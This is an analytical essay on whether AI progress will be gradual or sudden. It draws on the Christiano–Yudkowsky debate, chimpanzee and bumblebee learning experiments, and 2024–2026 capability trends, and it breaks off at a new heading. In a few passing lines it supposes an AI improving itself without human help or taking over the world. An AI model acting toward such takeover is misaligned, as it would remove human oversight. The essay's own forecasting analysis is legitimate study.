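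Each of the 14 chimpanzees that learned had watched at least nine successes first, and those that had watched more tended to learn sooner. On the researchers' most cautious estimate, seeing ten successes made a typical female learn more than five times as fast as she would have alone. But most of the chimpanzees never learned, including one, Renate, that had watched the solution 406 times. The experiment does not show whether the learners copied the actions or only learned which objects and places mattered.

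The results also depend on the task. In *Naïve, adult, captive chimpanzees do not socially learn how to make and use sharp stone tools* (2023), human demonstrators showed four chimpanzees from the same sanctuary how to make and use stone flakes. None learned, even after full demonstrations, whereas hominins were making flakes of this kind more than two million years ago. However, four animals are a very small sample, and a human may be a poor model for a chimpanzee to copy.

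*Bumblebees socially learn behaviour too complex to innovate alone*, also from 2024, reports a similar success in an insect. The researchers built a box that a bee could open only in two steps, with no reward for the first. Bees could not work out the solution alone, but some learned it from trained demonstrators. In earlier experiments, bumblebees learned to roll balls for a reward and improved on their demonstrator's method, although some bees could discover ball-rolling without a demonstrator.

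If a bumblebee can learn something it could not have invented, such learning cannot require a large or complex brain. That counts against the idea that the first steps towards culture were too complex for chimpanzees, though it is little evidence about language. But in both experiments, humans supplied the invention by training the first demonstrators. Being able to copy a difficult skill is no use to an animal if no others around it have such a skill, as Boyd and Richerson argued. Van Leeuwen and colleagues doubt that an inability to copy holds other species back. They suggest that chimpanzees may rely on social information less than humans do. Children copy almost anything they see, whereas most of the chimpanzees at the sanctuary watched for weeks without learning.

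### Breeding monkeys for civilization

Ngo illustrated the disagreement with a thought experiment. Suppose somebody breeds monkeys until they build a technological civilization, always choosing those that seem to be making the most progress towards one. Would the monkeys' progress be much smoother than that of our ancestors? Ngo thought Christiano would say yes, but leaned slightly towards no himself. He chose monkeys because chimpanzees might already be too close to a threshold to avoid a jump.

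Shah expected the monkeys to progress much more smoothly, provided the breeder could reward early signs of intelligence or culture, and could not see why Ngo leaned the other way. The condition is important because no monkey is making visible progress towards civilization, so a breeder who judged only by results would have nothing to choose between for a very long time. A breeder who rewarded accurate copying could start at once, but would have to know to reward it, so Ngo also asked whether AI developers will keep pursuing the right changes.

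They also used the word "useful" differently. Ngo reasoned that if evolution had merely overlooked the beginnings of culture, many species should benefit from them even without larger brains or better social skills. Shah asked whether a monkey with a mutation for a little culture would have more children. If it would not, natural selection would not favour the mutation, though the breeder would keep it. Ngo gave 40% to the possibility that cultural skills are not very useful to other species, and by "useful" he meant useful for fitness. Some of that 40% could support Christiano's view instead, since the breeder might want a skill that does nothing for a monkey's fitness, so Ngo's numbers probably overstate the case for a threshold.

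Selecting for the right thing might not be enough to make progress smooth, though. Suppose the breeder starts with monkeys that copy a skill correctly half the time, and raises this by one percentage point every ten generations. By the formula for chains of copying, a new skill would at first reach an average of 2 monkeys. This would rise to 2.5 after 100 generations, 5 after 300, 10 after 400 and 50 after 480. Most of the benefit would come in the last sixth of the programme, even though copying improved at a constant rate throughout.

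How sudden this looked would depend on the skills the monkeys had to learn. If many valuable skills were easy to copy, the monkeys would start accumulating them early, and their technology would improve gradually as they became able to keep harder ones. If nearly all valuable skills took many steps, like the ten-step house, the breeder might wait hundreds of generations for the first lasting technology and then see a lot of it at once.

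## Does the human case still show that small changes can bring large gains?

Yudkowsky accepts that natural selection was not aiming at technology, but replies that human evolution still shows what kinds of change are possible. If a modest number of genetic changes turned an ape into an animal that could build nuclear plants, then such changes exist, whatever selection favoured at the time. He made part of this argument in his first reaction in 2018 and set it out in full in 2021.

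### First reactions in 2018

Yudkowsky doubted that evolution's lack of selection for science and engineering answered the argument. His broader complaint, in *Quick Nate/Eliezer comments on discontinuity*, was that he found it hard to tell when AI Impacts was using the history of technology to estimate how much progress a given amount of effort brings, and when it was simply classing AI with ordinary technologies and demanding strong proof from anyone who disagreed. Human evolution can be used to check arguments of the first kind, since it is also a case of effort producing results, but arguments of the second kind are mostly about who has the burden of proof.

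The same post quotes Nate Soares, who then led the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, from a conversation about AI progress in general. Soares expected teams to build different kinds of systems, each improving along its own curve, with some curves very steep at the start. He said Google's search engine improved very steeply between not working and working a little. He also said AlphaZero, a game-playing program from DeepMind, was not just the earlier AlphaGo with more training. Its designers had rebuilt the architecture, and the new system learned much faster. Soares did not think the main issue was whether an AI system would leap ahead as it learned. He asked instead whether most improvement would come from existing systems moving along their curves or from new systems starting on steeper ones.

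Grace replied that by a discontinuity she usually meant one system doing much better than the previous one, and that a jump while a single system is learning matters only if it has that result. This brings the two views closer together. Grace would count a new system on a steep curve as a discontinuity if it soon left everything else far behind, as humans did with other apes. They could still disagree about how often this happens when, unlike in the case of chimpanzees, many people are already trying to improve the best existing system.

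### Why chimpanzees do not build nuclear plants

Christiano had written that chimpanzees are nearly useless because nothing optimized them to be useful. In the transcript of Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021), Yudkowsky answers that they are nearly useless because they are not general. Building a nuclear plant requires physics, chemistry, metallurgy and much else that no animal's ancestors ever practised. Natural selection was never going to select for each of these skills separately in one species. It favoured people who could chip handaxes, make water pouches and outwit one another, and the same kind of brain could later learn metallurgy. People also needed new ways of thinking, but these required no new genes, so they could spread much faster than genetic changes.

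His argument can be written out like this:

1. Natural selection works by adding genes, and it cannot add very many in a short time.
2. A chimpanzee contains only genes that did well at the things chimpanzees do.
3. Humans nevertheless became able to master a great many new domains at once.
4. So adding a fairly small number of genes to a chimpanzee-like animal can produce one that generalizes far more widely.
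5. So design space contains such changes, and AI researchers might come across one.

None of these steps depends on what selection favored. Christiano's objection even helps the argument in one respect. If selection favored handaxes and rivalry, most of what engineers can do is a by-product, which is what Yudkowsky means by generality. Had it favored engineering all along, those abilities might instead have come from many separate adaptations.

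He conceded that, since nothing had optimized humans or chimpanzees for generality, we should expect the curve to look "at least somewhat different" when people do aim for it. He thought this had already begun. MuZero, a DeepMind program that learned to play many games, and GPT-3, OpenAI's language model of 2020, each did better than a chimpanzee on many tasks, though he considered neither as smart or as deeply general as a chimpanzee. Because they could memorize shallow patterns from enormous datasets, they could do a wider range of tasks than an animal at a similar stage would. But he didn't think this justified a confident forecast that AI would first reach 95% of human depth, cover 80% of the domains and have 10% of the practical impact.

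Yudkowsky agreed that AI progress could take a different shape, which is much of what Christiano wanted from the comparison with chimpanzees. They still disagreed about how much weight to give the fact that such a change is possible at all.

### How small was the change?

The fourth step depends on the claim that few changes were needed. A week later, in a discussion with Christiano and Yudkowsky, Ajeya Cotra of the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy asked what would follow if humans differed from chimpanzees mostly in brain size. Yudkowsky said this would be "a pretty different world". In that world, evolution would have kept adding more of the same thing and predictably getting more of the same result, and intelligence would be less alarming.

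He didn't think we live in that world. If larger brains were enough, elephants and large dinosaurs should have become intelligent first, because extra brain tissue would have been a relatively smaller burden for them. He also recalled that the prefrontal cortex had expanded twice as fast as the rest of the human brain. He concluded that hominins already had better neural algorithms, which made each additional synapse, or connection between neurons, more useful to them than to a dinosaur.

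Christiano thought the difference was mostly size, or improvements that usually go along with size. He pointed out that birds are clever with small brains that use little energy. Most animals could presumably have had such brains too, so evolution doesn't necessarily make a change just because it would take little energy. Brains had also been growing unusually fast in both birds and primates long before humans appeared, so whatever made larger brains worth having was probably older than the split from chimpanzees.

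As a further rough check, he extrapolated from how brain size affects intelligence among living people, allowing for modest adaptations to culture. This put a chimpanzee about four standard deviations below the human average, like a person with an IQ of 40, which seemed about right to him. Yudkowsky objected that most people with such scores have damaged brains, not small ones. That is a good objection, and it is also risky to extrapolate so far beyond the range of healthy people.

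When questioned, Yudkowsky said that his model didn't require a major innovation after humans and chimpanzees split. He had mainly been explaining why hominins became intelligent when elephants and dinosaurs did not. He thought that, since natural selection is fairly smooth, about 95% of the necessary improvements should already have been present in their last common ancestor with chimpanzees. He did expect many smaller changes to brain circuitry since then. Christiano would accept a change as large as the one from older language models to the transformer, the design behind GPT-3, if there had been about ten like it earlier in evolution. Yudkowsky asked about 27 such changes since the split and 243 before it, and neither could say whose view that would support.

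This makes the change look less like one small addition. If humans are chimpanzees with larger brains and many minor adjustments, the large gain came at the end of a long series of steps, most of which humans share with chimpanzees. AI might already have passed the equivalents of the important steps. In a later conversation between Shulman and Yudkowsky, Cotra asked why the counterpart of evolution's innovation should lie in the future, when it could have been the invention of neural networks or of backpropagation, the standard method for working out how to adjust them.

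But a weaker version of the argument still holds. A series of fairly ordinary changes took a line of apes from simple tools to nuclear power plants, and AI developers can make a series of ordinary changes in a few years.

### A possible step need not be the next step

Christiano can accept that such a change exists and still expect gradual progress. He argued that developers try to make early systems as useful as they can. If generality is very valuable, they will give up speed or spend more to get it as early as possible, and the first general systems will be weak in other respects. He wrote that people tend instead to imagine a weak AI as a handicapped human, whose handicap shrinks until the system suddenly becomes general.

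Suppose that a mind's usefulness on unfamiliar problems equals its generality multiplied by its other mental skills. If a few mutations raise an ape's generality from 0 to 1 when its other skills are at 50, its usefulness jumps from 0 to 50. A developer who looks for generality from the start might find it when the system's other skills are only at 2. Usefulness then rises from 0 to 2, and grows as the other skills improve. The same change in generality produces a large jump only in the ape.

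Shah made a related point in the comments on *Continuing the takeoffs debate*. A program far more intelligent than any human is surely possible, he argued, but we can infer little from that about how suddenly AI will advance. He thinks that depends on whether we should expect AI developers to miss the simple changes that bring large gains.

Yudkowsky called Christiano's technical claim "very plausibly true". He expected AI to become general long before anyone built anything as complicated as a chimpanzee. But he did not think this implied a gradual takeoff. Once the first general system worked, someone could give it a hundred times as much computing power. It might also have skills that primates lacked when they began to think deeply, such as writing code, doing exact arithmetic and reading its own program. In the example, the other skills might already stand at 200 when the AI becomes general,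 which would make its jump larger than the ape's.

He also denied that a slightly worse version must have a slightly smaller effect. Evolution produced *Homo erectus*, which he called "a slightly worse human", before it produced modern humans, and *Homo erectus* made no progress toward reaching the Moon. Christiano would answer that nothing was selecting *Homo erectus* for spaceflight. He still accepted that a single AI project might improve abruptly, but he thought this would rarely happen to the best projects, because they have already made the easy gains.

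### Would anyone have invested in humans?

Christiano's answer assumes that weak generality is worth paying for. In November 2021, he and Yudkowsky argued about this using an imaginary product called G, which brains produce and can be used to make other things. Yudkowsky suggested that a small amount of G is nearly worthless, and that only a large amount beats what specialists can do. Even a thousand years ago, humans were not the fastest creatures on Earth, so an investor who wanted fast animals would have paid for better muscles and tendons in cheetahs and had no reason to copy humans until very late. AI developers might likewise put their money into specialized systems until a general one suddenly overtook them.

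This version of the argument is harder for Christiano to dismiss, because the investor does have foresight and can copy rivals. But early generality doesn't do the job the investor wants.

Christiano replied that the analogy leaves out the most valuable job, which is helping people design better robots or better AI. An AI that can do this is worth money even if it isn't a better robot itself. Humans are very good at breeding animals, but natural selection could not use that skill to produce faster cheetahs. A company can use a mediocre general AI in its research department as soon as it has one. Christiano therefore expected general AI to be "mediocre before it is great", and the mediocre version to be extremely valuable.

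Christiano and Yudkowsky agreed that they disagreed about timing. Christiano asked whether AI would begin to replace human designers two years before it could take over the world or one hour before. To Yudkowsky, an AI that could replace human designers sounded like one that was about to end the world or had already done so. Human evolution can't settle this because nothing in it corresponds to an AI research department.

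They also disagreed about how useful a good brain is without tools. Christiano thought that an elephant with a human brain adapted to its body would beat ordinary elephants even without weapons, because humans plan and control their movements so well. Yudkowsky thought that humans defeat large animals mainly by making weapons, which requires a lot of general intelligence. If Christiano is right, general intelligence brings benefits early, even in ordinary animal life. Christiano admitted that he knew little about animal motor control and might change his mind if he learned more.

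### Is smooth progress just assumed?

Yudkowsky's harshest criticism was that Christiano treats smooth progress as a default without arguing for it. As Yudkowsky described the reasoning, AI developers will be doing something different from what evolution was doing when the human jump happened, so AI may turn out differently, and so we should go back to expecting smooth progress. But AI could also turn out differently by progressing more suddenly. He said a proper argument would describe how effort turned into results in human evolution, explain why this produced a leap, and then show why the same relationship would produce a smooth curve for AI. He thought his own 2013 paper had at least attempted this.

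He also doubted that technology usually works as Christiano says. No cryptocurrency appeared a year before Bitcoin with 95% of the same ideas and a tenth as many transactions. No ape can drive a car with only ten times the accident rate of a human driver.

The criticism is fair about the comparison with chimpanzees, but Christiano's case for smooth progress rests on other technologies. In the later discussion with Cotra, he listed early computers, semiconductors, aeroplanes, rockets, cars, trains, factories, solar panels and genome sequencing among them. He asked Yudkowsky for an example of a sudden, large impact other than nuclear weapons, and Yudkowsky suggested the Wright brothers' aircraft. Christiano replied that it had to become much better before it mattered, and that this was closely related to why so few people had been working on flight. Bitcoin has the same weakness, since hardly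 anyone used it in its first year.

Shulman sided with Christiano. He said that nuclear weapons were an extreme case even among the jumps AI Impacts had collected, and that much of the gain in military power per dollar came only with the hydrogen bomb and over the following decade. He added that measured progress in computer hardware and software had not come in drastic jumps either.

So there is evidence for the default, but it may not apply to minds. Yudkowsky said he expected AGI to be different from coal, nuclear weapons or biotechnology, and a long list of ordinary technologies won't persuade someone who thinks so. The human case matters to him because it is the only example of a process that produced general intelligence.

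### How far can the human case move us?

Christiano wrote in his essay that the prior probability of his explanation "upper bounds the possible update about the nature of intelligence". The more plausible it is that a change in selection alone could have produced the human jump, the less we can learn about minds from the jump.

We can work this out with Bayes' rule. Compare two hypotheses: that the landscape of possible minds is steep near the human level, and that it is smooth. Let p be the probability that a change in selection would produce a jump like the human one in a smooth landscape. The probability of the jump in a steep landscape can't be more than 1. So the evidence favours the steep landscape by a factor of at most 1/p:

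odds of a steep landscape afterwards ≤ odds beforehand × 1/p

Suppose someone starts with a 20% credence in a steep landscape, or odds of 1 to 4 (0.25). If p is 0.3, the odds can rise to at most 0.25/0.3 = 0.83, a credence of about 45%. If p is 0.05, the odds can rise to at most 5, a credence of about 83%.

| Chance that selection alone would produce the jump (p) | Highest credence in a steep landscape, starting from 20% |
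|---|---|
| 0.5 | 33% |
| 0.3 | 45% |
| 0.1 | 71% |
| 0.05 | 83% |
| 0.01 | 96% |

These are upper limits, because evolution could have missed the steep part of a steep landscape and not produced humans. If a steep landscape would have produced such a jump only half the time, and p is 0.3, the evidence favours it by a factor of 0.5/0.3, or about 1.7, and the credence rises from 20% to about 29%.

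Much of the dispute is therefore about p, which is hard to estimate fairly because we already know what happened. We can't use Ngo's 45% credence that selection neglected useful cultural skills, since he reached it after taking the human record into account. We would have to imagine knowing about apes but not about humans, and then estimate how likely selection was to start favouring the skills behind technology and how likely this change was to open such an enormous gap. If we gave the first a probability of 0.5 and the second 0.2, p would be 0.1. Someone who finds it incredible that a change in selection could lead from apes to Moon landings without help from a steep landscape should choose a much lower number.

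The result also depends on whether we ask about our own ancestors or about animals in general. Suppose that 100 lines of animals each had an independent 1% chance of making the jump. The chance that at least one would make it is about 63%, and the species asking the question would be one that had made it. If p is 0.63, a 20% credence could rise to at most about 28%. Christiano's views fit this way of counting. He thought that if primates had not become intelligent first, elephants would quite likely have done so within perhaps 100 million years, and dinosaurs within hundreds of millions.

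Yudkowsky answered that theories which "excuse away the few contradictory datapoints we have" often have low prior probabilities. The warning is sensible, because Christiano was explaining a jump that everyone already knew about. But part of his explanation has independent support, since natural selection does favour only fitness and hominin brain growth did speed up. Yudkowsky also sets aside some of the human record. He said he has to explain at length why humans turning out fairly kind doesn't mean AI will.

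Yudkowsky's simplest point is that minds like ours are possible. The limit doesn't affect this point, because such minds are possible whether the landscape is smooth or steep, whatever value of p we choose. The limit applies only to the further conclusion that the route to them is steep.

### When did culture overtake evolution?

Christiano also compared the expectation that AI will start out improving itself at tremendous speed to a prediction that cultural evolution would be infinitely fast. He said the more obvious prediction is that culture overtakes biological evolution when the two are equally fast, because if culture had already been much faster, it would have taken over sooner.

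For AI, he imagined that each doubling of output would take about a year while humans did the research. Once AI took over, the next doubling would take six months, the one after that three months, and so on. Output doesn't jump when AI takes over, but if each doubling keeps taking half as long as the last, all the doublings after that point fit into a single year, unless physical limits prevent it.

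Yudkowsky asked when exactly in hominid history intelligence had been as fast as evolution, and doubted that such speeds could be measured. He also compared self-improvement to a nuclear chain reaction. If each fission causes 0.999 further fissions on average, the reaction dies out, but at 1.001 it keeps growing, so a tiny change in the design makes a huge difference to the output.

We can apply this to culture by supposing each generation passes on k times as much knowledge as it received. At k = 0.999, knowledge slowly disappears. At k = 1.001, it doubles in about 690 generations, or 17,000 years. Hominin brains took about 2.5 million years to double, so culture would already be growing nearly 150 times as fast as brains did. The two speeds would match at k of about 1.000007. The comparison is rough, since knowledge and brain volume are different things, but it shows that both men could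 be right, because culture must at some point be exactly as fast as biology but could pass that point very quickly.

The actual history looks slower, with some two million years between stone flakes and farming. Christiano thought that natural selection was changing brains remarkably fast by millions of years ago, and that culture was changing remarkably fast by hundreds of thousands of years ago and faster still by tens of thousands of years ago. He said an observer 20,000 years ago should have found it obvious that the transformation was only tens of thousands of years away.

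Yudkowsky suspected him of hindsight. He argued that five million or one million years ago, people who expected smooth progress would have dismissed the idea that brains could overtake evolution. Even 20,000 years ago, they would have said that hominids could eat only what their surroundings provided, and that handaxes were nothing compared with a liver or a wasp's sting. That may well be true, but it is an argument about how hard the change was to foresee, and even a gradual change can surprise almost everyone.

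### One capacity or many heuristics?

In the later conversation with Shulman, Shah tried to explain what underlies all this. On his account, Yudkowsky and Soares think a single capacity, which one might call general cognition or intelligence, is responsible for a mind's large effects on the world. In their view, it goes from absent to human level or above with nothing in between, and it did so between chimpanzees and humans. Rats, dogs and chimpanzees can do impressive things, but they don't have this capacity.

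Christiano, as Shah understood him, thinks either that no such capacity exists or that it appears well before a mind reaches human level. In this view, minds acquire increasingly general heuristics (methods that work on a range of problems), and their impact grows accordingly. Humans advanced unusually fast because the more general heuristics had not been very useful to earlier animals. Without the argument about selection, Christiano would find it hard to explain why heuristics that became so powerful had such small effects for so long.

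Yudkowsky described his own view in similar terms that November. He said that general intelligence has a central part that starts working once enough pieces come together, and that a great deal of it then has to accumulate before it can do big things. He compared this to adding a gear to a machine so that things begin to happen, perhaps slowly at first, rather than turning up a dial by 50% and having everything happen 50% faster.

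Cotra described the difference between Yudkowsky's and Christiano's views in terms of how long an AI system would need to improve itself to an extremely high level without human help. For a system that can't do it at all, the time is infinite. She thought Yudkowsky expected the time to fall from infinity straight to something fairly short, while Christiano expected it to fall to something very long and then keep shrinking. Christiano agreed that this was probably their main disagreement.

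The evidence from animals fits Christiano's picture better in some ways. Chimpanzees can learn a trick that none of them could invent, and pigeons can gradually improve a route, so pieces of what makes humans powerful exist separately. But Yudkowsky's view allows for this, because he says the pieces achieve little until they come together. The value of copying rises steeply once it becomes accurate enough, which shows how that could happen.

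Shah doubted that any bet could settle the matter in time, because the two views agree about almost everything until the single capacity appears. Shulman suggested a test anyway. He would take Yudkowsky's view much more seriously if one discovery, far more important than the transformer, caused sudden large improvements in AI's ability to program or to solve problems from the Putnam, a difficult university mathematics competition. Yudkowsky agreed that such jumps were much more likely on his view than on Christiano's, but said that his view did not require them and that he was not predicting any within three years. Years of smooth progress would therefore be only slight evidence against his view.

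## Do AI developers select for the right thing all along?

Christiano expects AI to improve smoothly because developers will select for usefulness throughout, whereas natural selection came to favour technology late, if at all. But AI systems undergo several kinds of selection. A training algorithm adjusts a neural network to improve a numerical score. The company then compares its models and releases the ones it prefers, and customers choose among companies. Customers have presumably always wanted useful systems, but the score usually measures something other than usefulness, and in 2024 leading companies began to rely much more on a different score.

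### Ideas that a whole field overlooks

In *Continuing the takeoffs debate*, Ngo argued that Christiano's objection fails if AI researchers are also likely to spend a long time overlooking some simple way to make their systems much more useful. He gave the example of *Perceptrons*, a 1969 book by Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert on the limits of simple neural networks. After it appeared, the field dismissed the approach that now underlies nearly all of AI. Hardly anyone was then building neural networks, so customers could not choose them.

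Ngo also suspected that if we had never seen an example of cultural learning, we would not have predicted that it would bring chimpanzees huge gains in fitness. AI researchers do have humans as an example of which traits matter, but he thought this helped only so much, because nobody understands well how human intelligence works. Neural networks are hard to understand too, because a training algorithm sets the connections inside them, whereas engineers choose every part of a bridge. Researchers therefore have little feel for what makes a network work and may miss an important idea.

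Shah found it strange to expect more jumps from worse researchers. He argued that people who understand more can make more fundamental discoveries, and that these discoveries cause jumps, as happened with nuclear weapons. Ngo replied that people can be clever enough to find a powerful change when they look in the right direction, but still spend years looking in the wrong one. Both points seem right. A jump requires a large discovery that comes late, so it would come from researchers who are good enough to make the discovery but not good enough to make it early.

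Even if developers discover an important idea late, AI may not suddenly become much more useful. Ngo noted that people can fill in for whatever an AI lacks. A system that cannot plan may still be worth paying for if a person does the planning, whereas an animal has to be good at everything it needs to survive. Large discontinuities are rare in AI Impacts' data, so if fields overlook large ideas as often as Ngo suggests, finding those ideas late must seldom cause one. Ngo doubted that this record carries over to AI, partly because computing power keeps growing while an idea goes undiscovered. That growth matters because, as Davidson (2026) points out in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, some ideas bring larger gains at larger scale.

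### When training produces the wrong ability

Developers could know exactly which abilities they want and still train a system that has different ones, which Ngo called capabilities misspecification. Developers may be unable to give the system good feedback, build realistic training environments, or get several AIs to interact in the right way. He thought they might build AGI by optimizing for whichever tasks are easiest to measure and seem to require high intelligence, and hoping that the skills carry over to everything else.

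He cited GPT-3, which OpenAI trained to predict text. The training algorithm shows the model a passage, and the model assigns a probability to each possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. The score, called the loss, is the average surprise at the tokens that actually follow:

loss = −(1/N) × Σ ln p(correct token)

N is the number of tokens. If the model gives every correct token a probability of 25%, the loss is ln 4, or about 1.39, and it falls to about 0.69 if the probability rises to 50%. A model has to learn a lot of grammar, facts and reasoning to predict text well, so the loss is a good but imperfect proxy for usefulness. For example, if a programmer posted code with a bug in it, training rewards the model for predicting the bug.

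In the terms used for natural selection, prediction is the target metric here and the ability to write working code is a side metric. Christiano's premise does not guarantee that a side metric will improve smoothly. *My Thoughts on Takeoff Speeds* doubts that researchers will find a true measure of intelligence to optimize until they have much better theories of it. But Christiano only needs them to notice quickly when a substitute measure stops serving their customers, and to change it.

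### A single project and the whole frontier

Christiano replies that single projects may improve suddenly while the best system in the world does not, because the leading projects have already made the easy gains. Suppose ten laboratories have scores of 1 through 10, and every five weeks or so the one in last place makes a breakthrough and gains ten points. Each laboratory then makes about one large leap a year, but the best score rises by only one point at a time. If each breakthrough added a hundred points instead, or if there were only one laboratory, the best score would leap too.

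So the reply depends on dense competition, which takes money. Christiano said it is easier to improve things that people have not spent much on. He used this to explain AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat one of the world's best Go players in 2016. Individual programmers had built many of the earlier Go programs before a large laboratory took up the problem. Even so, he thought the jump equalled only a few years of progress at the earlier pace. He expected the industry to have invested trillions of dollars by the time AI transformed the world, which would leave no such easy improvements. But he conceded that his view would move towards Yudkowsky's if investment jumped, for example from $100 billion in total to $1 trillion in a single year.

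Yudkowsky thought that investors might spend trillions of dollars and still miss the technology that mattered, just as most spending on transport before the Wright brothers flew did not go toward airplanes. He argued that new technology very often comes from places with so little investment that possibly no one else is trying the same thing. For Christiano to be right, everyone would have to know roughly which path leads to AGI and how profitable each step will be.

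Ngo, who had a different worry, expected capabilities misspecification to grow as AI systems become more general and harder to understand. He thought it plausible that this problem had never yet held back the field as a whole. But the same was true of alignment problems, where an AI pursues goals its developers did not intend, and many people expect those to grow for roughly the same reasons.

### Why 50% and 30% do not make 15%

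Ngo gave a 50% probability to his first claim, that simple changes would make animals much better at accumulating culture, and 30% to the claim that humans will continually pursue all simple yet powerful changes to their AIs. A commenter reasoned that Christiano needs both claims to be true, so the chance that Christiano is wrong should be 1 − 0.5 × 0.3 = 85%.

This multiplication assumes that the two claims are independent, but Ngo wrote in a separate exchange with Shah that they seem closely tied. Very clever researchers might find a gradual route even through a rugged landscape of possible minds, and researchers who keep missing key ideas might make sudden progress even in a smooth one. If we know only the two probabilities, the chance that both claims are true could be anything from 0% to 30%, so the commenter's 85% could be anything from 70% to 100%.

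The larger problem is that the second claim is much stronger than Christiano needs. If developers neglected a single simple and powerful change for a few years, the claim would be false, but Christiano's forecast would still be roughly right if that change turned out to be worth eight months of ordinary progress. Readers also disagreed about which side the first claim supports. Shah thought that if simple changes can greatly improve an ape, this supports a fast takeoff, whereas Ngo treated it as support for Christiano. The product of the two numbers therefore doesn't measure the strength of either side's case.

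### A new target in 2024

Developers have since changed what they train for, which provides some evidence about the effects of doing so. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, describes two stages of training. The model first learns to predict text, which is called pretraining. It then attempts tasks, and training makes successful attempts more likely, which is called reinforcement learning. Companies had used reinforcement learning for years, largely to make chatbots helpful and polite. From 2024 they increasingly used it on mathematics and programming problems whose answers a computer can check.

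Suppose a model makes eight attempts at a programming problem and two of them pass the tests. A pass counts as 1 and a failure as 0, so the average is 0.25. A simple version of the method raises the probability of each successful attempt in proportion to 1 − 0.25 = 0.75, and lowers the probability of each failed one in proportion to 0.25. Over many problems, the model becomes more likely to take steps that lead to working code, including some that people rarely write down, such as checking their own work. OpenAI's o1, released in 2024, was the first widely known "reasoning model" trained this way to think at length before answering.

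This was a real change of target, because a model can improve greatly on the new score without improving on the old one. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) reports figures from Kaplan that show this for four OpenAI models. The index in the last column measures general capability, and a lower loss means better prediction.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
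| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4.5 was the best of the four at predicting text, but o1 and o3 were more capable. Three successive versions of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet had nearly the same loss, while their scores rose from 130 to 133 to 140. Someone tracking only the loss would have missed most of the improvement.

Christiano had written that evolution can shift from ignoring a skill to favouring it, and that nothing analogous would happen to AI projects. Something analogous did happen at the level of training, but companies already wanted models that were good at programming. OpenAI, for example, had released Codex, a model for writing code, in 2021. Companies then found a better way to select for this skill, as dairy breeders did for the traits they wanted when DNA tests let them choose bulls earlier.

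It also shows how investment in one part of a field can jump while the field's total budget grows steadily. As an invented example, suppose that spending on training triples every year, and that reinforcement learning's share of it rises from 1% to 50% in two years. Total spending grows 9-fold, but spending on reinforcement learning grows 450-fold. After that, reinforcement learning's share can at most double, so its growth has to slow.

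### Did the trends break?

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combines many tests into a single scale called the Epoch Capabilities Index. The best score on this index began to rise about 90% faster in April 2024. The group also found a 40% acceleration in October 2024 in a measure from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. Both accelerations roughly coincide with the rise of reasoning models.

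METR estimates an AI's time horizon, the task length at which it succeeds half the time. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that METR measures task length by timing human experts on a set of mostly software tasks. A two-hour horizon refers to the experts' time, and the AI is usually several times faster than people on tasks it can do. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes in August 2025.

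METR updated the measure with much longer tasks in November 2026 (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*, 2026). Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that the best models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, could then complete tasks that take a person about a working week. The last doubling time below is also from Faisal, and the earlier ones are from Ryan Greenblatt's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025).

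| Period | Time for the horizon to double | Growth in a year |
|---|---|---|
| Historical average | 210 days | 3.3 times |
| 2024 | 185 days | 3.9 times |
| 2025, up to August | 135 days | 6.5 times |
| Late 2026 | about 110 days | 10 times |

Progress sped up considerably, but the table does not show a sudden leap. Greenblatt had seen fairly compelling arguments that a huge increase in reinforcement learning would bring very fast progress in 2025, perhaps an 8-hour horizon by August. Instead, progress was somewhat faster than before, without any very large jumps. *METR Time Horizons*, an essay from earlier in 2026, also put growth at about 10 times a year, but predicted a slowdown in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning made up a sizable share of computing costs. The slowdown had not appeared by late 2026.

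These figures are less exact than they look. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that different ways of handling uncertainty in the human times change the doubling time by less than 10%, but that a systematic error in those times could make each horizon too long or too short by a factor of 2.3. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that tasks of 2 minutes and 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AIs, while difficulty rises steadily for longer tasks. Raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours. This could explain some of the growth in earlier years, but not the growth since GPT-5, whose horizon was already well past 30 minutes.

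The speed-up was also uneven. Epoch AI found it on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers. It found no speed-up on WeirdML V2, a test whose format has not been a focus of reinforcement learning, although it had only about a year of earlier data for comparison. *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* measured the length of the tasks that models can complete without writing out their reasoning. That length is only about three minutes for models like GPT-5.5, and it has doubled about once a year since 2019.

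Models are weaker still where nobody can check success automatically. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of them useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. This looks like a mild case of capabilities misspecification, because companies would pay a great deal for good research judgment but can much more easily train models to pass tests.

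The pattern fits Christiano's account of evolution fairly well. Once developers began selecting for performance on checkable tasks, progress on those tasks sped up, while abilities they hardly selected for kept improving at their old pace. The speedup was much smaller than in the rise of humans, perhaps because pretraining had already improved the same skills. In the two-trait model of foraging and technology, progress on the neglected skill also speeds up much less when the two skills overlap heavily.

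It also bears on Ngo's 30%. Reinforcement learning is older than deep learning, and programmers have always tested code automatically, so training language models on checkable tasks was arguably a simple and powerful change that the field was slow to pursue. If so, the answer to Ngo's question was already no by 2024. We can estimate the size of the resulting jump as AI Impacts does, by dividing the extra points by the usual yearly gain. Among Kaplan's examples, o1 scored 9.5 points higher than the best earlier model, a version of Claude Sonnet. Anthropic estimates its own trend on this index at about 13.6 points a year up to early 2026. At that rate, the gap equals about eight months of progress, or about seventeen months if the earlier pace was half as fast. Both are well short of the discontinuities AI Impacts calls rare, which exceed ten years of progress.

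### One break or two?

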